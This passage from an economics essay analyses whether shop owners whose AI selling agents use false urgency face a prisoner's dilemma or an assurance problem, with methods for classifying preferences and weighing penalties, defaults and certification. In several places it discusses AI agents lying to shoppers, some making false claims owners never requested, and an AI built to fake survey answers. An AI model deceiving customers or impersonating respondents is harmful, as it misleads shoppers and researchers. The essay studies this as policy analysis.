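The rule has to bind enough shops. If it covered only five, each exempt shop would have five restrained rivals, and an owner with an assurance preference would still do slightly better with aggression (5.1 against 4.9). A researcher who saw no change would wrongly conclude that the exempt owners wanted the advantage.

He also needs a comparison group. If the share of exempt shops using false urgency fell from 90% to 50%, while the share among similar shops on another marketplace fell from 90% to 80%, the rule would account for about 30 points of the 40-point fall, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. Some of those 30 points might still arise because exempt owners expect the marketplace to extend the rule to them, or take the rule as a sign that shoppers have been complaining.

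*Laws that start at different times.* Online shops in different states compete for the same shoppers. Suppose one state's law binds three of ten shops from January, another's binds four more from July, and no law covers the other three. The uncovered shops have three restrained rivals in the spring and seven in the autumn. With the assurance numbers, they should continue until July and then stop. If they stop in January, they are probably reacting to something other than their rivals. Shops in the second state are less useful as evidence, because they may stop in the spring to prepare for their own law.

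This works only if each law applies to the sellers based in a state. A law that protects a state's shoppers binds everyone who sells to them. *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* studies a rule of that kind, Quebec's ban on advertising directed at children. The study's model predicts that established brands gain market share from a ban at the expense of newer ones, and the data support this. Some firms may therefore like such a ban much more than others. But since the ban applied to all the brands, we can't tell from it whether any of them would have advertised to children while the others held back.

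An agent vendor might switch false urgency off for all customers who have never touched the setting. Most of them will probably leave it off, which shows only that they don't care much or haven't noticed. Their inaction is still useful because it leaves more attentive owners facing mostly restrained rivals. The researcher should follow owners who had set their agents by hand before the change and whose settings the vendor left alone. Owners who keep false urgency on, knowing that most rivals' agents have stopped using it, probably want the advantage. Ideally the vendor would change the default only in randomly chosen markets and wouldn't explain why, since owners may otherwise read the new default as advice.

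### What evasion shows

When a rule binds everyone, an owner who secretly breaks it while her rivals comply gets the payoff from lone aggression, T, minus the penalty she expects. If she is sure that her rivals are complying, she breaks the rule only when T − R exceeds that expected penalty. Breaking it is then stronger evidence of a dilemma preference than aggression in an unregulated market, because she has risked a penalty to gain the advantage.

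Compliance is much weaker evidence. With the dilemma payoffs, an owner evades if the expected penalty lowers her payoff by 1 and complies if it lowers it by 3. In the second case she behaves just like an owner with an assurance preference, and the researcher can tell the two apart only if enforcement lapses.

Evasion can also come from suspicion that rivals are evading too. An owner with an assurance preference who thinks there is only a 30% chance that her rivals comply gains 1.5 on average from aggression, so a penalty of 1 won't stop her. If the marketplace then publishes convincing audits showing that her rivals have been complying, she should stop evading, while an owner who wanted the advantage will carry on. Before inferring either preference, the researcher should check the agent's instructions, since some agents make false claims that their owners never asked for.

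### Cigarette firms after the broadcast ban

The American ban on broadcast cigarette advertising, which took effect in January 1971, shows how hard it is to infer preferences from behaviour, even with decades of data. In this case, broadcast advertising corresponds to aggression. Economists often treat the ban as a way out of a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm advertised mainly to take customers from the others.

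In *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency*, Iwasaki and Tremblay (2009) used annual data from 1963 to 2002 to estimate the cheapest mix of inputs for producing and selling each year's cigarettes, and scored how far the industry was from it. Before the ban on broadcast advertising, broadcasts made up about 70% of advertising messages, far too much by this measure. The average score for misallocated marketing, where zero is ideal, fell from 0.24 before the ban to 0.02 between 1971 and 1986. Iwasaki and Tremblay call this consistent with a prisoner's dilemma.

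The evidence would be equally consistent with an assurance problem. If each firm had been willing to stay off television as long as the others did, but none trusted the others to, the industry would have overspent and the ban would have saved it the same amount. Iwasaki and Tremblay acknowledge in a footnote that their test is indirect. A direct test would have to show that a firm's profit rises when it advertises more while all its rivals keep to the level that is best for the group. That change in profit is T − R, measured in money. They note that such cases are generally not observed.

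The evidence that the firms gained from the ban (R > P) is mixed. Average overall cost inefficiency fell by about half after the ban, but by 1987–1998 it was slightly higher than before 1971. After adjusting for changes in demand and costs, Iwasaki and Tremblay found that the ban had a clear effect on the marketing mix but no statistically significant effect on overall cost. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, found that the ban reduced competition among the firms, and Iwasaki and Tremblay report that he also found higher profits. One study of tobacco companies' share prices found a benefit, but another, Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, found no sign that the ban raised returns.

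The firms also kept competing through advertising. Spending moved to print, according to *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999). Qi (2011), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, reports that total spending dropped sharply after the ban and then passed its old level within five years. The journal version, *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, attributes 74% of that increase to industry dynamics and 26% to learning. The firms obeyed the ban, and each bought other advertising while its rivals did the same. Firms with either preference might do this, so the increase does not prove a dilemma preference. A ban on false countdowns could similarly lead shops' agents to invent customer reviews instead.

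Time's *Tobacco* (1969) reports that the nine American manufacturers had themselves offered, before a Senate subcommittee, to end all their broadcast advertising by September 1970 at the latest, and had asked for protection from antitrust action. This suggests that they preferred a joint withdrawal to carrying on, but they also had other reasons to withdraw. A federal agency was already threatening to ban their commercials, and since 1967 the networks had been forced to broadcast antismoking messages, which the firms could hope would stop. A Cato Institute article points out that those messages did stop when the advertisements did, and describes the ban as a case of industry "using regulation for its own purposes". Once the law was in force, nobody could see whether a firm that was free to return to television would have done so while its rivals stayed away.

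### Voting for a helmet rule

Support for a rule is also behaviour, and people often take it as a sign that those who support it would behave well if others did. Schelling's bareheaded hockey players are a good check on this. In secret ballots, players almost always favour a rule requiring helmets, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005). Going without a helmet corresponds to aggression, so T is the value of being the only player without one. With the blender numbers, a player would make these choices:

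| Choice | Values compared | Dilemma preference | Assurance preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for a rule that binds everyone? | R and P | Yes (8 against 4) | Yes (8 against 4) |
| Wear a helmet when nobody else does? | S and P | No (1 against 4) | No (1 against 4) |
| Take it off when everyone else wears one and no rule forbids it? | T and R | Yes (10 against 8) | No (6 against 8) |

The ballots confirm that players prefer everyone wearing a helmet to no one wearing one (R exceeds P). Assurance and dilemma preferences differ only in whether a player would wear a helmet if all the others did, and no player faces that choice while the others play without helmets. Similarly, a poll in which 90% of shop owners favoured a ban on false urgency would not show whether an owner would stop using it if all the others did.

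Strong feelings don't show which preference a person has either. After Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins had a serious head injury, another player, Don Awrey, said he was going to start wearing a helmet and didn't care what anybody said. Schelling remarks that Boston television viewers knew he didn't wear one. Awrey may have feared that a helmet would put him at a disadvantage, enjoyed the edge of playing without one, or minded the ridicule more than he admitted.

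Ridicule complicates even the inference that R exceeds P. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but a baseball player doesn't look timid in a batting helmet that his league requires. Schelling also mentions boys who would never rent a tuxedo for a school dance on their own but like the idea of being forced to. So a vote for a rule shows that someone prefers restraint under a rule to general aggression, but he might value the same restraint less if everyone had merely agreed to it. A sales manager might welcome a ban on false urgency because she could cite it to a boss who wants higher numbers.

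A vote is even harder to interpret if the rule will be easy to break. An owner with a dilemma preference who expects to cheat unnoticed while her rivals obey compares T with P, or 10 with 4, so she has more reason to support a weak rule than a strict one. An owner with an assurance preference would rather obey if her rivals do, so she still compares 8 with 4. Enthusiasm for a ban without inspections may therefore come disproportionately from the owners most likely to break it.

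The details firms request in a rule can reveal more than whether they support it. An owner who lobbies for a ban on false urgency but also asks to exempt her own shop is choosing T over R, with her rivals' restraint guaranteed by law. She might want the exemption only to avoid paperwork, so the marketplace could offer to do the paperwork for her and see whether she still asks for it.

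## Classifying principals from noisy answers

Whichever method a researcher uses, some owners will misread a question or tick the wrong box. These errors don't cancel out in the count, because the larger group makes more of them. Suppose 1,000 owners say which agent they would use if all nine rivals were restrained. If 200 have a dilemma preference, 800 have an assurance preference, and 10% of the answers in each group are wrong, the researcher will count 260 dilemma preferences, made up of 180 correct answers and 80 wrong ones.

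| | Answer indicates dilemma | Answer indicates assurance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma preference | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Assurance preference | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The researcher would report that 26% of owners have a dilemma preference, when the true figure is 20%. Of the 260 owners he labels as dilemma, 180 (69%) have that preference, while 97% of those he labels as assurance are labeled correctly. If he picked "dilemma" owners for follow-up interviews, nearly a third of them would not have a dilemma preference.

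The rarer an attitude is, the more random answers inflate estimates of how common it is. In a study summarized by the Polarization Research Lab, the median estimate of support for political violence was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in earlier surveys. Measured support was much higher among inattentive respondents, who tended to answer at random or choose extreme options.

### Recovering the true share

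If the error rate *e* is the same for both preferences, the researcher can work backwards from the observed share:

true share = (observed share − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

Here that gives (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.20. If the error rates differ, let *a* be the share of dilemma owners he labels correctly and *b* the share of other owners he labels correctly. Then

true share = (observed share + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

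This correction dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. A researcher who had a model classify interviews with owners, as Anthropic did in Project Deal, would need it. The researcher can get *a* and *b* by having people label a sample of the interviews and comparing their labels with the model's. In one of the paper's examples, the model accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The uncorrected score is then too high when the true score is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

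The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 400 owners and a 10% error rate, the margin of error grows from about four percentage points either way to about five. With a 40% error rate it would be about 24 points, because the formula divides by 0.2 instead of 0.8. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the classifier is poor. These margins apply only if the error rate is known, and estimating it adds uncertainty.

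### Estimating errors from repeated questions

Researchers can't observe an owner's true preference directly, but they can estimate how often owners answer wrongly by asking the same question twice, with other questions in between. If an owner's preference hasn't changed and her errors are independent, her two answers differ only when exactly one is wrong. This happens with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the error rate, so at an error rate of 10%, 18% of owners contradict themselves. *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) uses this method to separate real violations of decision rules from random errors. In its worked example, 75% of people choose option A each time and 20% switch, which implies that the error rate is 11.3% and about 82% truly prefer A.

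Asking twice also improves the individual labels. Of the 1,000 owners, about 170 would give the dilemma answer twice, and 95% of them would have dilemma preferences. Among the 180 who switched answers, 20% would have dilemma preferences, the same share as in the whole market, so their answers don't help classify them.

Two answers per owner aren't enough to estimate how many have dilemma preferences if owners with one preference make more mistakes than owners with the other. In this example, 17% answered "dilemma" twice, 65% answered "assurance" twice and 18% switched. Those results fit any true dilemma share from about 16% to 40%, depending on how the errors are divided between the two groups. Asking a third time lets the researcher estimate both error rates. Birnbaum's 220 participants judged each problem four times.

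Repeating a question does not expose an error that an owner makes every time. She may consistently misunderstand the payoffs or overstate her honesty, or she may have had an AI fill in the questionnaire. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent whose answers were as coherent as a person's, although Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) think he overstates the danger.

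### Finite mixture models

The simplest way to classify owners who have answered several questions is one at a time, by majority. An owner who chooses aggression against restrained rivals in three of five questions gets the same label as one who chooses it in all five. A finite mixture model instead treats the answers as coming from a few types in unknown proportions, and estimates the types and the proportions together:

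1. The researcher picks a number of types, say two, and guesses how common each is and how its members answer. His guess might be that 20% of owners are a type that chooses aggression 90% of the time, and the rest a type that chooses it 10% of the time.
2. He calculates the probability that each owner belongs to each type. Three aggressive answers out of five give a 69% chance of the first type, and four give more than 99%.
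3. He re-estimates the proportions and the answering habits, counting the owner with three aggressive answers as 0.69 of a member of the first type and 0.31 of the second.
4. He repeats the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.
5. He starts again from other guesses, since the procedure can settle on a poor solution, and tries other numbers of types.

*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018) fitted such a model to 160 Swiss students who chose between ways of dividing money with another person. The researchers tried two, three and four types and kept three, which gave the clearest assignments and the most stable estimates. The two-type model missed a small group, and the four-type model split off a group that changed between sessions.

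About half the students were moderate altruists. When ahead, they would pay 15 cents to give the other person a dollar. Strong altruists, between 35% and 40% of the students, would pay 86 cents. The remaining tenth would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone who was ahead of them. In the inequality model, β is about 0.13 for moderate altruists and 0.46 for strong altruists. With the dilemma payoffs and one rival, a shopkeeper needs a β above 0.22 to prefer mutual restraint, so strong altruists would have an assurance preference and moderate altruists a dilemma preference.

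There was no purely selfish type, although 47% of the Zurich students in Miettinen and colleagues' game always defected when moving second. The two results are compatible because returning cooperation in that game required a β of at least 0.44, so a moderate altruist would look selfish.

Bruhin and colleagues also estimated each student's preferences separately, which let them test whether three types lose too much detail. Personality and demographic measures explained 5.9% of the variation in whether students repaid trust in other games. Adding predictions from the three types raised this to 34.9%. Replacing the types with individual estimates did no better, and using both raised the figure only to 37.4%. Much of the extra detail in the individual estimates was probably noise.

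For the shops, a mixture model is therefore better at estimating how common each preference is, but the researcher should report each owner's probabilities instead of assigning her to one type. He should also remember that he named the types himself, and that a group the model separates cleanly may differ from the others in how carefully its members read the questions rather than in what they want.

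### Do people keep their type?

Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation*, tested whether types carry over from one game to another. They had 232 American online workers play a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a four-player public goods game. Of those who matched their partner's move in the prisoner's dilemma, 93.3% were also conditional cooperators in the public goods game, but only 34.6% of those who always defected contributed nothing to the shared fund.

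The first figure is less impressive than it looks because 79.3% of all participants were conditional cooperators in the public goods game. About two-thirds of participants got the same label in both games, compared with about half expected by chance. Part of the problem is that "conditional cooperator" covers anyone who gives more when others do. Nearly 80% of people who matched the others' contributions almost exactly had also matched in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 50% of those who raised their contributions more slowly. Eichenseer and Moser also suggest that confused people may look cooperative in the longer public goods task.

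Types are moderately stable over time. In *Temporal stability and psychological foundations of cooperation preferences*, Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012) had the same people play a public goods game three times over five months. Conditional cooperators made up 56% to 60% of the group each time, and free riders 19% to 25%. But only two-thirds of individuals kept their type from one session to the next, and half kept it in all three. Among Bruhin and colleagues' students, 76% had the same type in both sessions.

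Some of this switching is error. If about 20% of the labels in each session were wrong, a third of people would appear to change even if nobody did. But if error were the only cause, sessions five months apart should agree as well as sessions two and a half months apart. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Volk and colleagues found 0.37 and 0.46 for sessions two and a half months apart and 0.29 for sessions five months apart. That suggests some real change, though with about 70 people the difference could be luck.

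Experience may change people's strategies more than time does. In *The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020), 134 students in Trento stated their replies for money in each of ten rounds, with a new partner each round, and saw the result every time. A student counted as stable if their first-round strategy was also their most common one in the last five rounds. Of the students who began as selfish, 77.1% were stable, compared with only 29.6% of those who began by matching their partner exactly. Many of the matchers who weren't stable became unconditional defectors, and almost nobody moved the other way.

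As defection spread, the defectors came largely from the students whose first answers looked most like deliberate reciprocity. If the students had merely been confused at first, random-looking strategies should have become rarer instead. The defectors may have learned that matching earned them less, or lost their goodwill after meeting other defectors. Some may also have matched early on because they might meet the same people again. Showing students how their partners would have replied made no difference, which Andreozzi and colleagues take as a point in favour of learning. Asking an owner the same question three times in one afternoon wouldn't reveal this kind of change.

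### A preference belongs to a setting

Even a person whose attitudes never change can have different preferences in different markets. Suppose a woman with a β of 0.3 is selling a sofa against one other seller, and the payoffs are the dilemma numbers. She has an assurance preference, because her β is above the required 0.22. She then applies for a job against one other applicant, and being the only one whose agent exaggerates is worth 20 instead of 10. The required β rises to 0.63, so she has a dilemma preference. If she then bids for a procurement contract against nine firms, with the original payoffs and her employer's money at stake, she would need a β of 0.72 to have an assurance preference.

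Results for haggling over furniture therefore may not carry over to job applications or procurement. Baader and colleagues' games suggest that they may not even carry over to more expensive furniture. The population also matters. *The Stability of Conditional Cooperation* (2019), an earlier version of Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral's paper, compares seven samples in which the share of conditional cooperators ranged from 42% to 81%.

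The weight a person puts on other people's earnings may carry over from one market to another. A researcher could estimate this weight once and use it to predict the person's preference in each market, but should test those predictions. The estimated weights for the students who disliked being behind implied that they would never repay trust, but they often did when it cost them little.

### Reporting individual cut-offs

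Many owners will restrain their agents only if enough rivals do. With ten shops, an owner's cut-off is the smallest number of restrained rivals at which she chooses restraint and continues to choose it for every higher number. With the straight-line assurance values, it is six. The researcher should report how many owners have each cut-off, as in this invented example with 100 owners:

| Restrained rivals, of nine | Owners with this cut-off | Owners who would hold back at this number |
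|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 14 |
| 5 | 12 | 26 |
| 6 | 18 | 44 |
| 7 | 10 | 54 |
| 8 | 8 | 62 |
| 9 | 14 | 76 |
| Never | 20 | – |
| No clear cut-off | 4 | – |

A single question about nine restrained rivals would show that about three-quarters of these owners would hold back, but the last column shows that only 44 would if three of the nine cheated. An average cut-off would hide this difference, and it can't include the 20 owners who would never hold back. A researcher who needs one number can report that at least seven rivals must hold back before half of the owners would.

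Errors can badly distort cut-offs. Suppose the researcher sets an owner's cut-off at the first row where she ticks "restrained". If 10% of ticks are wrong, an owner who would never hold back has a 65% chance of ticking "restrained" at least once in ten rows, which would give her a cut-off she doesn't have. Choosing the cut-off that contradicts the fewest of her answers is safer. If two fit equally well, the researcher should report both.

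### A study that combines the methods

Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social preferences, beliefs, and the dynamics of free riding*, provide a model for a combined study. They collected paid conditional contributions and also people's beliefs about what others would give, to find out whether cooperation declines because of preferences, beliefs or both. A version for 400 shop owners could run as follows:

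1. **Payoffs.** The researcher runs the uniform and mixed markets with simulated shoppers and shows owners what each kind of agent earned.
2. **Beliefs.** Each owner states how likely she thinks it is that none, one, two and so on up to nine of her rivals will choose restraint. Accurate forecasts earn a bonus.
3. **A blind choice.** She picks an agent without knowing what her rivals picked. This comes before the conditional questions, which might change her idea of what is appropriate.
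4. **Conditional choices.** She picks an agent for each number of restrained rivals from zero to nine, and then chooses between ten restrained agents and ten aggressive ones. A random draw decides which of her choices, including the blind one, the researcher carries out and pays for.
5. **Repeats.** The rows for zero and nine restrained rivals and the final choice between the two uniform markets each appear three times, spread among other questions.
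6. **A second session.** Some weeks later, after owners have seen their results, they answer again. Half of them face the same payoffs and half face a larger gain from lone aggression, which helps to separate the effect of experience from the effect of temptation.

The blind choice is a check on the owners' other answers. An owner with a cut-off of six should send an aggressive agent if she is confident that only three rivals will hold back, and a restrained one if she is confident that eight will. If most blind choices fit the owners' conditional answers and beliefs, the researcher has good reason to trust the classification. If many owners expect eight restrained rivals and say they would hold back in that case, but send aggressive agents, their conditional answers probably make them look more restrained than they are.

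## What the answer changes in policy

Suppose a marketplace has run such a study and wants to end false urgency among its ten blender shops. If the owners have assurance preferences, the marketplace has to convince each of them that enough rivals will avoid false urgency too. If they have dilemma preferences, convincing them won't help, and the marketplace has to change how much they earn by being honest or lying.

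### How much trust, or how large a penalty

Let q again be the probability an owner gives to all her rivals holding back, with all of them aggressive otherwise. Restraint is better for her when q(R − T) exceeds (1 − q)(P − S). If R is above T, that means

q > (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

The right-hand side is her belief threshold. With the assurance numbers, it is 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6. The marketplace can raise her belief above 0.6 or lower the threshold, for example by promising free advertising to any honest shop that loses sales to lying rivals. If this raised S from 1 to 2.5, the threshold would fall to 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43.

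An owner with a dilemma preference would rather lie, however confident she is that her rivals will be honest. The free advertising doesn't change that, because she would get it only if her rivals lied.

A penalty helps because it lowers both T and P. Once the average penalty for lying exceeds 2, T falls below R and an owner's dilemma becomes an assurance problem. If it exceeds 3, P also falls below S, and restraint is best whatever her rivals do.

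| Average penalty for lying | Owner with a dilemma preference | Owner with an assurance preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always lies | Holds back if her belief is above 0.6 |
| 1 | Always lies | Holds back if her belief is above 0.4 |
| 2.5 | Holds back if her belief is above 0.5 | Holds back if her belief is above 0.1 |
| More than 3 | Always holds back | Always holds back |

The average penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the marketplace catches one liar in five, the fines have to exceed 10 and 15 units to reach the two levels. At $100 a unit, that is $1,000 and $1,500 every three months, while being the only liar is worth $1,000 over the same period. Some small shops couldn't pay, and raising a fine beyond what a shop can pay doesn't deter it any further. If the marketplace also mistakenly fines one honest shop in twenty, lying raises the risk of a fine by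 only 15 percentage points, so the fines have to exceed 13.3 and 20 units.

Better detection is therefore often more practical than larger fines. A marketplace that hosts the agents and checks every conversation might catch nearly all false claims, so fines slightly above 2 and 3 would be enough. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, distinguish agent markets that people design from those that emerge without a plan. They expect the present course to lead to the second kind, with few barriers between the agents' trading and the rest of the economy. In such a market, a shop could avoid the checks by selling its blenders on another site.

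### Information, defaults and law

A marketplace can publish how often each shop's agent lies, an AI developer can make restraint the default for its agents, and a government can fine shops for false urgency. How well each measure works depends on what the shop owners want.

| Instrument | Assurance preferences | Dilemma preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures or certificates | Can be enough, if owners believe them | Fail unless honesty brings in enough extra business |
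| Restrained agents from a developer | Last if enough rivals use them | Fail if owners can cheaply switch |
| Enforced law | Needs only light penalties, perhaps for a limited time | Needs lasting penalties of sufficient size |

Published figures describe only past conduct. A certificate has the same weakness, because a shop can rewrite its agent's instructions the day after the agent passes the test. Repeated spot checks would make either more convincing.

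A certificate must also cover the conduct that worries rivals. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, reports that Anthropic's researchers compared AI agents with human ones. An American stockbroker has to seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether they have understood their client. These standards protect the client, but an agent could meet them and still lie to shoppers, so they wouldn't reassure a rival.

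Certificates can work under dilemma preferences if shoppers notice them and care enough to give honest shops more business. Extra business worth 2.5 to every honest shop would raise both R and S by 2.5, which would affect an owner's choice exactly as a penalty of 2.5 would.

If owners have assurance preferences, a law may be needed only for a short time. Suppose the marketplace enforces a ban for three months and then stops. An owner with the assurance numbers would lose 2 by lying again while the others held back, so she should keep holding back unless she takes the end of enforcement as a sign that her rivals will start again. Owners with dilemma preferences would gain 2 by lying, so they would go back to it.

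If all ten owners prefer general aggression to general restraint, the case for a rule rests on the harm to shoppers, and the owners will probably oppose it. They will also have less reason to report one another, so the marketplace shouldn't leave enforcement to their trade association. When P is 9 and the other dilemma numbers stay the same, the average penalty must exceed 8 to make restraint each owner's best choice whatever rivals do. If 20% of violations are detected, the fine must exceed 40.

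### When users leave a restrained developer

Suppose all ten shops use agents from one developer, which makes the agents refuse to lie about stock, demand or deadlines. A second developer then offers agents that will lie. With the dilemma numbers, the first shop to switch gains 2, so it switches unless doing so costs more than that. The gain grows as others switch, reaching 3 for the last shop. With the assurance numbers, a shop would lose 2 by switching first, so it stays.

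The developer's share of the market matters too. If it supplies only two of the ten shops and the other eight lie, each of the two would gain by switching, whether it has the assurance preference (about 2.4) or the dilemma preference (about 2.9). Losing these customers therefore doesn't show that they wanted an advantage. If the developer supplied seven shops, each would have six restrained rivals, and those with the assurance preference would stay. Several smaller developers could together reach the same share by adopting the same restraint.

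A developer can also keep its users by having a better model. Colliander's article gives figures for Project Swap, Anthropic's book-trading experiment with 201 participants. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, while the other half also tried to get everyone a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to the stronger Opus improved its results six times as much, so a principal who gave up Opus for a ruthless Haiku would have done worse.

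That comparison may not carry over to the blender market. The ruthless agents were haggling over unwanted books, and nothing suggests that they had permission to lie. Anthropic also says that it didn't make its earlier market, Project Deal, especially competitive or adversarial. And users won't stay for a better model unless they notice that it's better. Many participants in Project Deal didn't notice when they had the weaker one, but a shop owner can easily see that her agent refuses to invent a deadline.

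The developers' role became more than hypothetical in October 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for agents dealing with other agents whose goals conflict with theirs. Anthropic was also reportedly asking law firms how lawyers serve a client while seeking a fair result. According to 凤凰网, the report relied on unnamed sources and Anthropic declined to comment. No published account says the norms would forbid bluffing or false urgency.

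Anthropic was considering, among other questions, how wary an agent should be of another AI. Business AM's *Anthropic souhaite apprendre à des agents IA à négocier comme des avocats* (2026) describes the aim as caution without excessive distrust. For a principal with an assurance preference, setting that wariness is close to choosing the agent's q. If there is an 80% chance that rivals will hold back but the agent puts it at 50%, the agent will lie even though its principal would have wanted restraint. If the agent is too trusting, it will hold back when rivals lie, and lose 3. For a principal with a dilemma preference, correcting the agent's estimate makes no difference.

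Anthropic had also explored having users sign a document that confirms an agent's task and the rules it must follow. If rivals could inspect the document, it might help convince them that the agent would hold back. It could also help a regulator, because an owner who had signed a rule against false claims would find it harder to say she never considered the matter. But an owner who wants the advantage can choose a developer that doesn't ask for a signature. A lawyer who breaks professional rules can lose her licence, but a developer has no such power over a user who leaves. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", although ordinary laws against deceiving customers may still apply.

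### What each mistake costs

If the marketplace mistakes dilemma preferences for assurance preferences, it may rely on a voluntary pact that soon collapses. If it makes the opposite mistake, it pays for enforcement that nobody needed. Suppose that enforcement costs 1 per shop and always works, while a pact works only under assurance preferences. Each shop then ends up with the following value:

| Policy | Assurance preferences | Dilemma preferences |
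|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pact | 8 | 4 |
| Enforced rule | 7 | 7 |

Each shop loses 3 if the marketplace chooses the pact when owners have dilemma preferences, and 1 if it enforces the rule when they have assurance preferences. If the marketplace doesn't know which preferences the owners have, it should enforce the rule when it thinks the chance of dilemma preferences is above 25%.

The figure would rise to 40% if needless enforcement also weakened owners' willingness to hold back, causing a further loss of 1 under assurance preferences. It would then fall to 22% if the lying that followed a failed pact also caused shoppers a loss of 4 per shop.

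A marketplace that tries a pact first and enforces later could easily misread the result. Owners with assurance preferences will also abandon a pact if they doubt one another. The marketplace should therefore publish from the beginning who is complying, so that it can tell distrust from a wish to gain an advantage over those who comply. A pact that holds can also mislead when a ban is already likely, as it was when the cigarette manufacturers offered to leave television, because the threat of the ban may be what keeps owners complying.

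### Can penalties weaken willing restraint?

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa where parents often collected their children late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for being ten or more minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres rose from an average of 8 a week to about 16 while the fine applied. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, and late arrivals then averaged about 19 a week. The other four centres had no such increase.

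Gneezy and Rustichini think the parents learned something from the fine. Before it, they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often. Afterwards they had reason to believe that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, less than the price of an hour's babysitting, and they had no reason to forget this when the fine ended. Similarly, an owner who vaguely fears expulsion from the marketplace might lie more once she learns that the penalty is $50. But Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine works like this, and they suggest that a very large one would have stopped the lateness.

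*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up with ten centres and records for each family, again found that lateness rose under a fine and stayed high after the fine ended. The increase was larger among families who had often been late before. That is mildly reassuring for the shops, because the people most willing to hold back changed the least.

Late pick-ups fell, rather than rose, after the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced fines. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, report a drop from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013 across the town's 32 leisure centres. The town had consulted parents and explained the trouble that lateness caused for staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit these features,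 but their figures compare one year with the next in a single town, so something else may have caused the drop. Lateness was also much rarer there before the fines, at about 0.6% of pick-ups, compared with roughly 5% in Haifa.

Deschamps and Pénin argue that parents are punctual partly because they believe other parents are, which makes punctuality resemble an assurance problem. A fine can then help keep punctual parents willing to be on time by showing them that others won't get away with being late.

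In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to online respondents, who expected to be late less often when there was a fine. The researchers also didn't find the change in moral attitudes that the original study had suggested. But respondents were only predicting what they would do, and they had no children waiting to be picked up.

In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) reviewed fifty experiments with more than 26,000 people from 36 countries. They call it crowding out when an incentive weakens people's social or moral motives, and crowding in when it strengthens them. Crowding in was less common, appearing in 31% of the experiments.

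Crowding out doesn't necessarily make an incentive backfire. In one experiment, German students contributed to a shared fund, and the largest contributor received a bonus. Crowding out reduced the effect of raising the bonus by 26%, but the high bonus still increased average contributions from 37 units to 53. In another experiment, Colombian villagers took 44% less from a shared resource than the amount that would have maximized their individual earnings. When they faced a small fine, they took 55% less than the most profitable amount under the fine, so their restraint seems to have grown.

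Crowding out could turn a shop owner's assurance preference into a dilemma preference. Suppose her money payoffs are the dilemma numbers, but she would give up 2.5 to avoid lying. A new fine costs her 1 on average, and she starts to see lying as a business expense, so she would now give up only 0.5 to avoid it. The fine and her remaining dislike of lying total 1.5, less than the 2 she gains by being the only liar. An average penalty of 3.1 would have kept her honest even if she had stopped minding altogether, so a small fine is riskier than either a large one or none.

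Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite experiments in which crowding out was stronger among people who already had stronger social motives. So the risk of crowding out is greatest among owners who hold back on principle. An owner who holds back because cheated shoppers don't return has no scruple for a fine to weaken. The marketplace can distinguish the two kinds of owner by comparing their choices with measured earnings. If R exceeds T in money alone, the marketplace has less reason to worry about crowding out.

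Penalties can also make owners more suspicious of one another. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes mention tax authorities that announce stiff penalties and so reveal that cheating is common. They treat this as a change in beliefs rather than crowding out, but it matters just as much to an owner with an assurance preference. Suppose announcing a fine lowers her belief in her rivals' restraint from 0.7 to 0.5. If the fine averages 0.3, it lowers her threshold only from 0.6 to 0.54, which is still above her belief, so she starts lying.

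It's uncertain how much of this applies to firms. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes warn that the experiments involve social dilemmas and sharing, where people have social motives that they could lose, and provide little evidence about shopping or cleaning hotel rooms. The parents in Haifa also weren't competing for customers, as firms do. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (2026) cites a study in which pay did not weaken the motivation of developers working on Apache, a widely used free web server. People who already think of a decision as business may have less social motivation to lose when money is introduced.

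### Would a strict law be enough?

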